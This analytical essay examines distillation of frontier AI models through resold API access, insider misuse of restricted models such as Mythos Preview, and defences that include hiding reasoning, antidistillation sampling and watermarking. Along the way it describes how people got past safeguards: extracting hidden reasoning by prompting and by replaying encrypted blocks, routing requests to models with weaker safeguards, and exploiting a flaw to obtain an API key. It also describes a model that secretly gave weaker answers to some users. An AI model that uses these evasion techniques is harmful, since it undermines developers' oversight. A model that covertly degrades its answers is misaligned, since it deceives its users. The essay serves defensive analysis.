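The matches for GPT-5 are hard to believe. On competition maths, the supposed GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5, which a 9-billion-parameter model from that generation could not have done. The fingerprints probably show that these services were providing something other than the standard GPT-5, but they don't show what it was.

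A model could pass the test and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on all three services, but it scored about 37% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had turned off or reduced its reasoning to save money. That explanation seems insufficient, because models could pass such exams in 2023 without a separate reasoning stage. The three services also gave almost identical results, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier or a setting that cut answers short.

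The team found no relationship between a service's price and its loss of accuracy, although with 24 data points they could have detected only a strong one.

A second audit found similar problems. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial services that offer several developers' models, and found undisclosed model swaps, lost context and bills that didn't match the advertised prices. To check whether a service secretly drops old messages to save money, the researchers used a 25-turn conversation in which the user states a preference, changes it halfway through and asks about it at the end.

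A seller can also swap models for only some of the requests, which a customer can't detect from any single answer. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a statistical test for this that takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in API charges. When one request in ten went to a different model, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. But the researchers tried it on two open-weight models and did the scoring on their own chips. A customer who suspects a fake Claude can't do the same, because they have no genuine copy of Claude to score against.

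### What fake answers do to the training data

Substitution makes genuine text more expensive, but not by enough to spoil the bargain. If a relay charges a fraction *p* of the official price and a share *s* of its answers come from another model, the cost of genuine output, again as a fraction of the official price, is

$$\frac{p}{1-s}$$

If resold access costs 14 cents on the dollar and half the answers are fake, a dollar's worth of real output costs 28 cents. The official price would be lower only if more than 86% of the answers were fake. This assumes that the fake answers are useless but not harmful.

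Resold outputs that come from a mix of models may still be useful for training general skills, since wrong answers and weaker teachers did little harm in the experiments by Guha and colleagues. For example, a buyer could still benefit from a set of programming examples written partly by Claude and partly by Qwen, though they could have produced the Qwen part without a reseller.

Dilution does more damage when the buyer wants something that only the newest model can do. That model is usually the most expensive, so sellers gain most by faking it. A large laboratory can protect itself. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to see whether a developer is tampering with its model's answers, and these checks should also expose a bad substitute. Buyers of old logs are worse off because they can't put test questions to the model that produced them.

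### Has anyone resold a restricted tier?

The evidence above concerns models that developers sell to the public. The agencies' lists of distilled models include Claude Fable 5 but neither Mythos model, and the audits tested ordinary commercial versions. The closest thing to an exception is Anthropic's statement in February 2026 that people most commonly set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up organisations. Anthropic did not say that any of those accounts had relaxed safeguards or that anyone had resold them.

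This doesn't rule out private sales. Anthropic would soon notice a reseller who advertised Mythos 5 on a shopping site, so any trade in access to it would be less open than the trade in ordinary Claude access.

Attackers use resellers. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the autumn's AI-assisted attacks had relied on hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists resold access as a tool for hacking and phishing as well as distillation. The NCSC didn't mention restricted models in its statement, and it said the weaknesses that attackers exploited were not new. A reseller gives an attacker anonymity and a fresh account after a ban, but the attacker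 still needs a jailbreak to get answers that the public version refuses.

#### Why a short list is easier to police

The resale market depends on accounts being cheap to replace. An organisation's approval for a restricted tier is harder to replace, because an organisation that loses it has to persuade the developer to trust it again. It also risks its contract and its reputation.

Suspicious accounts are also easier to investigate when few people have access. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one honest user in a thousand. Among 10 million ordinary customers, it would flag 10,000, too many to investigate individually. If 200 organisations each had 75 approved users, it would flag 15, and the developer could phone them all. The developer also knows what each organisation is supposed to be doing, so it could more easily notice a sudden flood of unrelated requests. A relay on the public market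 can hide such a flood among its other customers' requests.

These advantages shrink as the list grows. OpenAI and Anthropic now admit verified individuals to their lowest restricted tiers, and the grey market already sells proof of identity. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person, and that iris scans collected in Cambodia and Kenya for an earlier scheme sold for less than $30. A hired applicant with a real passport would be much harder to spot than a fake company, though the account would still have only one person's permissions and would draw attention if dozens of people used it.

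## What happens when people with approved access misuse it?

The harm depends on how they use their access. Using a restricted model to attack a hospital causes immediate harm. Someone who copies the model's answers to train another model probably can't collect enough to reproduce its general abilities, although a few thousand could help with one narrow skill. In the only well-documented case, a group that got into Claude Mythos Preview apparently used it for neither purpose. How quickly the group got in and how long it stayed are more worrying than what it did with the model.

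### The Mythos Preview incident

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported, on April 21, that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source and documents. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

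An extract from Bloomberg's report, in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, describes a channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. One member evaluated Anthropic's models as a contractor and had permission to use some of them for this work. To get into Mythos, the group used this person's access and made an educated guess about the model's online location, using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up.

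The source said that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc. Its members had avoided cybersecurity prompts and asked for things like simple websites, hoping Anthropic wouldn't notice. They also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* points out that CISA, the US agency that protects critical infrastructure, had no access to Mythos Preview at the time.

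Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. It said it had no evidence that the access had gone further or affected its core systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group could still use the model when Bloomberg published its story, so the access lasted at least two weeks.

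Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, describes what is probably the same incident. According to The Next Web's summary in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outside tip in April led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, firms whose workers rate and write training examples. The contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it and said that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data.

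The month, the route and the two weeks match Bloomberg's story. But Bloomberg described a contractor who used legitimate permissions and a good guess rather than a stolen key, so these could be two separate incidents.

In either case, an outsider's report, not Anthropic's own monitoring, alerted the company. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, concluded that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. That doesn't follow, since the group had a member with unusual access. But a more careful intruder would have had less reason to give Bloomberg a demonstration, and Anthropic might not have found out.

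### Why longer lists are weaker

The contractors in the August report worked for Anthropic's suppliers, not for the organisations Anthropic had approved to use the model. A count of approved organisations therefore leaves out many of the people who might gain access.

The last published count of organisations with access to Mythos is about 200, reported on June 2 in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic suspended the model later that month, then restored access first to a set of US organisations. The product page for the current model, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, mentions only "a set of vetted organizations". The total is probably higher now that the company takes applications through its verification programmes. Lindner thought thousands of people had access in April, when only about 50 organisations did.

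Suppose that *n* people have access, that each has the same chance *p* of misusing it in a given year, and that they act independently. One person behaves with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them behave with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one misuse is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The table gives some illustrative values.

| People with access | *P* if *p* is 1 in 100,000 | *P* if *p* is 1 in 10,000 |
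|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 50,000 | 39% | 99% |

If each of 10,000 users has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the model in a given year, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will do so within the year. If the restriction only has to last six months, the chance falls to about 39%.

Nobody knows the real value of *p*, but 1 in 10,000 is plausible. According to the August report, roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The few who obtained the API key worked on those platforms, which makes the rate about 1 in 10,000. This estimate is crude because it counts only the people Anthropic found out about. The vendors' screening was also poor, so the figure for a bank's security team could be much lower.

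The same workforce provides some evidence about worse behaviour. For those eleven months, a faulty setting switched off the biology filters on all of the workforce's traffic. Anthropic later had another Claude model search the transcripts. After Anthropic excluded its own teams' work and deliberate safety testing, 62 flagged transcripts remained. Staff read them and found no clearly concerning misuse. Finding no cases among 50,000 people implies, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1 in 17,000. But that assumes the search would have caught a real case, and most of these people presumably didn't know the filters were off.

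#### When people don't act independently

The formula is wrong when one cause affects many people at once. Suppose the 10,000 users work at 100 firms, and everyone at a firm misbehaves together or not at all, because the firm has a corrupt manager or a shared password. That leaves only 100 independent chances, so *P* falls from 63% to 1%. The expected number of people misusing the model is still one a year, but they come in groups of 100, and rarely. The flaw in the vendors' platform was a mild case of this because it let in several people at once.

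Deliberate recruitment works in the other direction. A foreign intelligence service looks for employees who are in debt or have family it can threaten, rather than waiting for one to misuse access by chance. A longer list of approved organisations gives it more people to choose from. The average *p* also tends to rise as the list grows, because a developer usually starts with the organisations it trusts most.

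### Attacks, copied answers and finished work

The probability of misuse covers very different kinds of loss. The most immediate comes from a direct attack. An approved user doesn't need a jailbreak, because Anthropic had its classifiers monitor the first Glasswing partners' requests without blocking them. Closing the account ends the danger from the model, but the damage already done remains.

There is little sign of such attacks so far. In its September threat intelligence report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) found only one case of misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models, which was illicit distillation. The report would not include attacks that Anthropic failed to detect.

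Closing an account doesn't recover the answers its user has already copied. According to the vendors' figures, the 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models, an average of 2,660 each. Someone who saved every exchange from an ordinary job would have a few thousand training examples after some months.

That is too few for broad distillation. Even DeepSeek's small student models learned from 800,000 examples. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model gets measurably better at coding, hacking or biology. Four average contractors who pooled their exchanges would meet the transcript threshold.

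A few thousand examples are more useful to a buyer who wants one skill and already has a strong model. A thousand were enough to make s1 good at competition maths. A similar number of complete, successful break-ins could train a model to sometimes succeed on its own, and reinforcement learning could then make it more reliable. Restricted tiers exist to protect this kind of skill, so the small set of examples an insider can collect is more useful for getting around the restriction than its size suggests. Nobody has published a test of this with exploits.

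thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers distillation by far the most worrying use that the contractors could have made of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs of the incident and rated the risk as low, though its assessment concerned biological weapons. If the Discord group told Bloomberg the truth, it came away with the code for some simple websites.

#### Work that is meant to leave

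Approved users also produce code, reports and repairs for other people, and much of this work becomes public without anyone breaking a rule. Anthropic reported in its first update on Glasswing that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source software. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real. Those firms and the software's maintainers have to see the findings, whether or not they are allowed to use the model.

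Once a repair is public, the flaw can become a practice problem for another model, because the old version of the software still contains it and a program can check whether an attack works. The hacking test ExploitBench consists of such flaws. A repair can therefore help train other models even though it leaves out the first model's method. This probably adds little, because software developers already disclose tens of thousands of flaws a year. Preventing it would mean leaving the flaws unrepaired, which would defeat the purpose of the programme.

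### Insiders elsewhere

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who had signed the usual confidentiality agreements, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. He eventually took more than 1,000 files about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI. Google discovered the copying at the end of 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI start-up. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

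An older and much more damaging case involved nuclear technology. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Like the contractor in Bloomberg's story, Khan worked for a supplier rather than for the company whose secrets he had access to.

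Both men took designs, which can hold most of what a competitor needs in a few hundred pages. No single answer from a language model contains its skill at hacking, so these cases are a better guide to the theft of weights or training methods than to the copying of outputs.

The closest comparison for direct misuse is the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, Ivins carried out the attack after years of approved work on vaccines.

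People remember these cases because the damage was serious, so they are no help in estimating how often insiders go wrong.

### What holds approved users back?

Each organisation has to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Contract terms such as OpenAI's ban on resale also give an organisation good reason not to misuse that access. An employee who is about to leave for a rival has much less reason to comply with such terms, as Ding's agreements with Google showed.

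Anthropic keeps 30 days of Mythos traffic by default because a hacking campaign can consist of requests that each look harmless. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company has caught several attacks only by examining many requests together over time, including some in which an intruder had taken over a customer's account.

Thirty days is short compared with the 19 months between Ding's first uploads and their discovery. For now, customers in the Cyber Verification Program who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. If one of their employees misused the model and a tip arrived a month later, Anthropic would have no transcripts of its own to review.

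The planned replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring. Prompts and answers stay on the customer's own systems, and the monitoring checks them there. This should close most of the gap, provided that an insider who administers those systems can't tamper with the records.

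A cap on volume would do little to prevent copying. The $100 million in credits that Anthropic promised to Glasswing comes to about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations. At Mythos 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 10,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would cost $4,000, or 0.2% of one organisation's share. A cap low enough to prevent this would also prevent anyone from searching a large program for flaws. Limits on individual users could expose someone who suddenly starts collecting answers in bulk, but not an employee who keeps a copy of their assigned work, because the copying happens on the employer's computers and adds nothing to the traffic Anthropic sees.

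## Can outputs be made harder to collect or learn from?

Developers can make a model's outputs slower and more expensive to collect, but no method tested so far reliably stops a capable company from learning from outputs it already has. Detection has usually caught large campaigns only after they had gathered millions of answers. Hiding a model's reasoning or deliberately altering its text loses most of its effect once the student model, the one trained on the outputs, goes through reinforcement learning (RL), even when it seemed effective in tests straight after fine-tuning. Watermarks can reveal copying afterwards but can't prevent it.

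### Recognising the collectors

Since a single request for training data can look harmless, Anthropic's detection systems look for volume, repetition and coordination. Its example is a prompt that tells Claude it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights backed by complete reasoning. A consultant might send this prompt once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts would suggest that someone is collecting training data. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise developers to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage.

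When Anthropic sees signs of resale, or of use from a country it doesn't serve, it can demand proof of identity and ban anyone who fails to provide it. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can act against them together. Anthropic disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese companies between February and September, according to its *Threat intelligence report* (2026).

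Those companies had collected a great deal by then. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. At that peak rate, Alibaba could collect 2.25 million exchanges, the number of examples in Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set, in less than a day, and Anthropic would have had to stop it sooner than that. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

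A cap on requests per account would have slowed Alibaba, whose roughly 3,500 accounts averaged about 860 exchanges a day each at the peak, but it would not have stopped Moonshot. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some for training. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, which is fewer than six per account per day and too few for any usable cap to block. The requests also came from customers doing real work, so they probably lacked the repetition that makes other campaigns detectable.

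This kind of detection also cannot catch companies that buy saved conversations, such as relay logs. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on Claude conversations it bought from data vendors.

Detection also burdens honest users. Researchers who compare models send thousands of similar questions by script and often ask for the reasoning, so they are likely to resemble collectors. Under the terms in *Covered Models*, Anthropic stores prompts and answers for 30 days by default for Fable 5 and its successors as well as Mythos, and automated systems review them. An organisation that can't allow this storage has to use an older model, unless it qualifies for a temporary exemption.

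Even with stored traffic, it is hard to recognise a campaign while it is under way. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that examining batches of related requests is more promising than protecting each answer separately. But they think current systems that do this mostly find campaigns after the fact, because collectors spread their requests over many accounts and locations.

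#### What companies can learn from each other

Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu (which trades abroad as Z.AI) tried to collect Fable's answers on hacking. Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results, and Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees then collected answers from another US company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says the employees chose these two models because they judged the models' safeguards to be weaker.

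The domain gate therefore protected Fable, but Zhipu still had an American model to learn from. Neither US company could have seen the whole campaign from its own records. Sharing information can fill such gaps, and Anthropic passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. One company's list of suspect accounts may also expose someone else's campaign. Some accounts Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

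In its April 2026 memo, the White House promised to share information about distillation attempts with US companies and help them coordinate, according to the security association ASIS. Sharing information can make bans faster and more complete, so Lawfare's dismissal of the plan as "a little governmental fist-shaking" seems too harsh on that part. But collectors can replace banned accounts, and shared lists don't strengthen safeguards at the company where they are weakest, which is the kind of target Zhipu looked for.

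### Hiding the reasoning

Claude's API returns the model's raw reasoning only in encrypted form, so collectors have tried to make Claude repeat its reasoning in readable text. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. In a long conversation, the customer's software sends the encrypted block of reasoning back with each new message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also recovered full reasoning traces by replaying encrypted blocks in new sessions.

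Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how the company changed its API in response. The API now returns an error unless each block of saved reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. This check applies to every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31 on some slightly older models. On several models, a block also works only for the account that created it or one linked to it, so a collector can't move saved reasoning to a new account after a ban.

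Some honest developers have to rewrite their software as a result. Many programs shorten the early part of a long conversation to save space, which can now trigger the error. Developers can have the API drop the affected reasoning instead, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for.

Closing these holes may achieve less than expected, because the summaries and answers meant for customers can be enough to train another model. Javaheri and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using only the summarised reasoning and answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. Straight after fine-tuning, it did worse than a version trained on the full traces. After both went through RL, they performed essentially the same on the harder maths tests. The results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

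This is probably because an approximate account of the reasoning is enough to give the student its first successes, which RL can then build on. The experiments covered only maths, no student that went through RL had more than 3 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately left out the companies' most capable models. The result may not carry over to long programming tasks or much larger students. Still, earlier tests of distillation defences, including Anthropic's own in its August risk report, stopped after fine-tuning, according to Javaheri and colleagues, so they could not have revealed this problem.

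Hidden reasoning also makes models harder to study. Google no longer shows the Gemini traces that made s1 possible, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why. Anyone examining how a leading closed model reached an answer now has to rely on a summary. Summaries also help keep passwords and other secrets a model has memorised from leaking through its reasoning, a benefit unrelated to distillation.

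### Altering the answers

Antidistillation sampling is an attempt to produce text that people can use but students can't learn from. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, exploit the fact that a model often has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence. Training on some of these would help a student, while training on others would slightly harm it. The method makes the harmful ones more likely:

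$$p_{\text{release}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\tau}\; e^{\lambda \Delta(v)}$$

Here *p<sub>T</sub>* is the teacher's own probability for token *v*, *τ* is the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. Δ(*v*) estimates how much a student's error on some chosen task, such as maths, would rise if it trained on *v*. If *λ*Δ is 0.7 higher for one token than for another, the defence doubles the odds of sampling the first rather than the second.

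Calculating Δ directly would require a trial training step for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues avoid this with a small stand-in for the student, called a proxy:

$$\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p_{P'}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{P}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\epsilon}$$

*P* is the proxy, and *P*′ is a copy whose weights the researchers have moved by a tiny amount, set by *ε*, in the direction that makes it worse at the task. If *P*′ gives a token a higher probability than *P* does, training a student on that token would tend to make the student worse at the task too. The developer makes the copy once and then runs both small models alongside the teacher.

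In their experiment, the teacher had 7 billion parameters and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The proxy was a Qwen model, so the defence didn't depend on knowing which model the collector would train. The teacher could still answer 70% of the questions correctly while producing traces that made the student worse when it trained on them. To make ordinary text equally useless for training, the researchers had to add so much randomness that the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

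Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, used the same three models but added a student that adapts its training to the defence. They also proposed a cheaper defence called product of experts, which blends the teacher's probabilities with the proxy's:

$$p_{\text{release}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{1-\gamma}\; p_P(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{\gamma}$$

A larger *γ* more strongly suppresses text that is much more probable under the teacher than under a weak model, which is the text a student would learn the most from. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MATH, which is harder.

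| Test and defence | Teacher | Student that doesn't adapt | Student that adapts | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

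On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's accuracy by 5 points and the student's by 23 if the student doesn't adapt. If the student adapts, both lose about 5 points, so the defence hurts paying customers as much as the collector. Customers would get about 40% more wrong answers and wait almost three times as long for each response. On MATH, the teacher loses less than a point, but a student that adapts loses only about two.

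RL then removes most of the defence's remaining effect. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's score by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the student after RL almost matched one trained on an undefended teacher, and it did better than it would have with RL alone. Only the highest strength had a lasting effect, but customers would not pay for a teacher that had lost 86% of its score.

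Other researchers have tried to fix particular weaknesses. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) warns that collectors can easily filter out the earlier kind of poisoned trace, and proposes a version that is harder to spot. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) changes the reasoning after the teacher has written it, though Allouah and colleagues found that this can make the traces much worse. The method in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) corrupts the style of the text, and it still harmed the student after an automatic paraphraser reworded the text. This result is encouraging, but paraphrasing is a mild test compared with RL.

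#### Altering only suspects' answers

A developer could alter answers only for suspected collectors, leaving most customers unaffected. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to such users to make distillation less useful.

Anthropic had already tried a similar approach in June and abandoned it within days. The first version of Fable 5 secretly gave weaker help with requests about developing leading language models, such as work on training infrastructure or AI chips. According to the system card, Anthropic's technical description of the model, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The fallback for suspected distillation was visible to users from the start.

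The secrecy caused an outcry. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Lambert called the plan "appalling" and critics feared for academic research. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that on June 11 Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" and said it would hand these requests visibly to Opus 4.8 too.

There is a reasonable case for hiding a fallback from someone who is collecting outputs, because a visible one immediately reveals which accounts and prompts no longer work. Zhipu moved to other models because it noticed that its results were poor. If it had not noticed, it might have trained on those results.

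But an honest customer can't appeal a decision they don't know about, and a researcher might publish test results for a model that had been deliberately weakened. Since the Chinese companies reportedly check answers for tampering, hidden changes would be most likely to fool people who have no reason to check. A developer certain enough about an account to corrupt its answers could usually close the account instead.

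### Marking the answers

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a text that readers can't see but the developer can detect. In August 2026 Anthropic announced one for future Claude models. A model normally chooses at random among words that would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that with the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice, so anyone with the key can check whether a text fits the pattern.

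In a simplified version, the key labels each possible choice 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the watermark makes 1s slightly more common. If a text contains *n* such choices and *k* of them are 1s, the evidence for a watermark is

$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

If 52% of 10,000 choices are 1s, *z* is 4. Unmarked text would score that high only about three times in 100,000. The pattern is far too weak to detect in one sentence but becomes clear in a long text.

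A student model that learns to imitate watermarked text also picks up some of the watermark's pattern, which researchers call radioactivity. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports detecting this with a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when no more than 5% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), students picked up a watermark even when the teacher only scored their answers. The watermark was still detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more. This could matter in practice because Anthropic says DeepSeek and Zhipu both used Claude as a grader.

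Claude's watermark has several drawbacks as evidence of distillation. Anthropic introduced it to comply with the EU's AI Act, not to catch collectors. It is sparse in factual text and code, where often only one continuation is right, and programming is one of the skills collectors want most. Completely rewriting the text removes it. It also contains no information about the customer, so a mark in a student model would point to Claude but not to the accounts that collected the text.

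Anthropic announced its watermark after Moonshot released Kimi K3, so the watermark can't settle the argument about that model either. As marked text spreads online, later models may also pick up the pattern even if nobody deliberately collected Claude's answers.

### Taking the best models off the API

Lambert wrote on Interconnects in February that fully preventing distillation "seems almost impossible" when people can reach a model in so many ways. He expects others to train on the outputs as long as developers sell their best models through an API. A developer that considers the risk extreme could instead offer its strongest models only inside its own products.

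How much this would help depends on the product. An API lets customers write their own instructions and gives them the model's text to keep. A service that did all its work on the developer's servers and delivered only a finished report or program would reveal much less about how the model produced it. A chat app or a coding assistant would be a much weaker barrier, because people can automate a chat app and a coding assistant still reveals each command it runs. Lambert points out that Anthropic hadn't said whether the campaigns it described in February used the API, the chat app or Claude Code.

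The commercial cost of giving up these APIs would be high, because other companies build products on them. Lambert predicted that no leading developer would risk giving up its API any time soon. Anthropic still sells Fable 5.2 through its own API and three large cloud platforms.

Anthropic keeps its Mythos models away from the general public, and it said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil them. That is only weak evidence that the restriction would survive a determined attempt, because the collectors could get answers from Opus models through fake accounts and so had less reason to try the harder task of getting them from Mythos.

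## What does the record of export controls show about leakage?

Export controls have held back China's AI companies even though large numbers of banned chips reached them. A developer needs thousands of chips to train a leading model, so each smuggled server meets only a small part of its need. By contrast, a single leak of information can supply everyone. In the 1990s, anyone determined to get encryption software could do so despite US export limits. Answers copied from a restricted model spread as easily as software, but people who want to train a model on them still need chips.

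### How many chips were smuggled?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s.

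Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. First, it added up the smuggling alleged in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the amount each one sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

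That agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both methods depend on guesses about hidden activity. Two cases also make up almost 90% of the documented total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, but explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could locate about 86,000 of them, and the other 50,000 may or may not be in China.

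Earlier estimates were lower. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Its central estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing power smuggled each year tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because smugglers moved to newer, more powerful chips.

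Prosecutors have since brought more cases. In August 2026, Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior manager at Nvidia, in a case involving 130 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes four US cases, filed between November 2025 and October 2026, that involve about $974 million in hardware. In each case, a front company, one of them a Florida property company, bought the chips legally, the paperwork named a customer who never received them, and a broker in South-East Asia sent them on to China. Transfer stations work in much the same way, since the seller sees an acceptable customer and somebody else gets the product.

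### Renting chips instead of importing them

Chinese companies could also use banned chips in other countries' data centres. US rules generally allowed this until November 2026. Estimates of smuggling don't include this use, which has given Chinese developers more computing power than the chips inside China provide.

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, among Nvidia's most powerful, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). He also accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Importing the servers into China without a licence would have broken US rules, but it is less clear that using the chips in Thailand did.

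*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports a second, more detailed allegation, based on financing documents that Bloomberg obtained. The documents record a deal in August for Moonshot to rent 32 servers in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for about $65 million. The servers' owner describes itself as a drone distributor and bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner.

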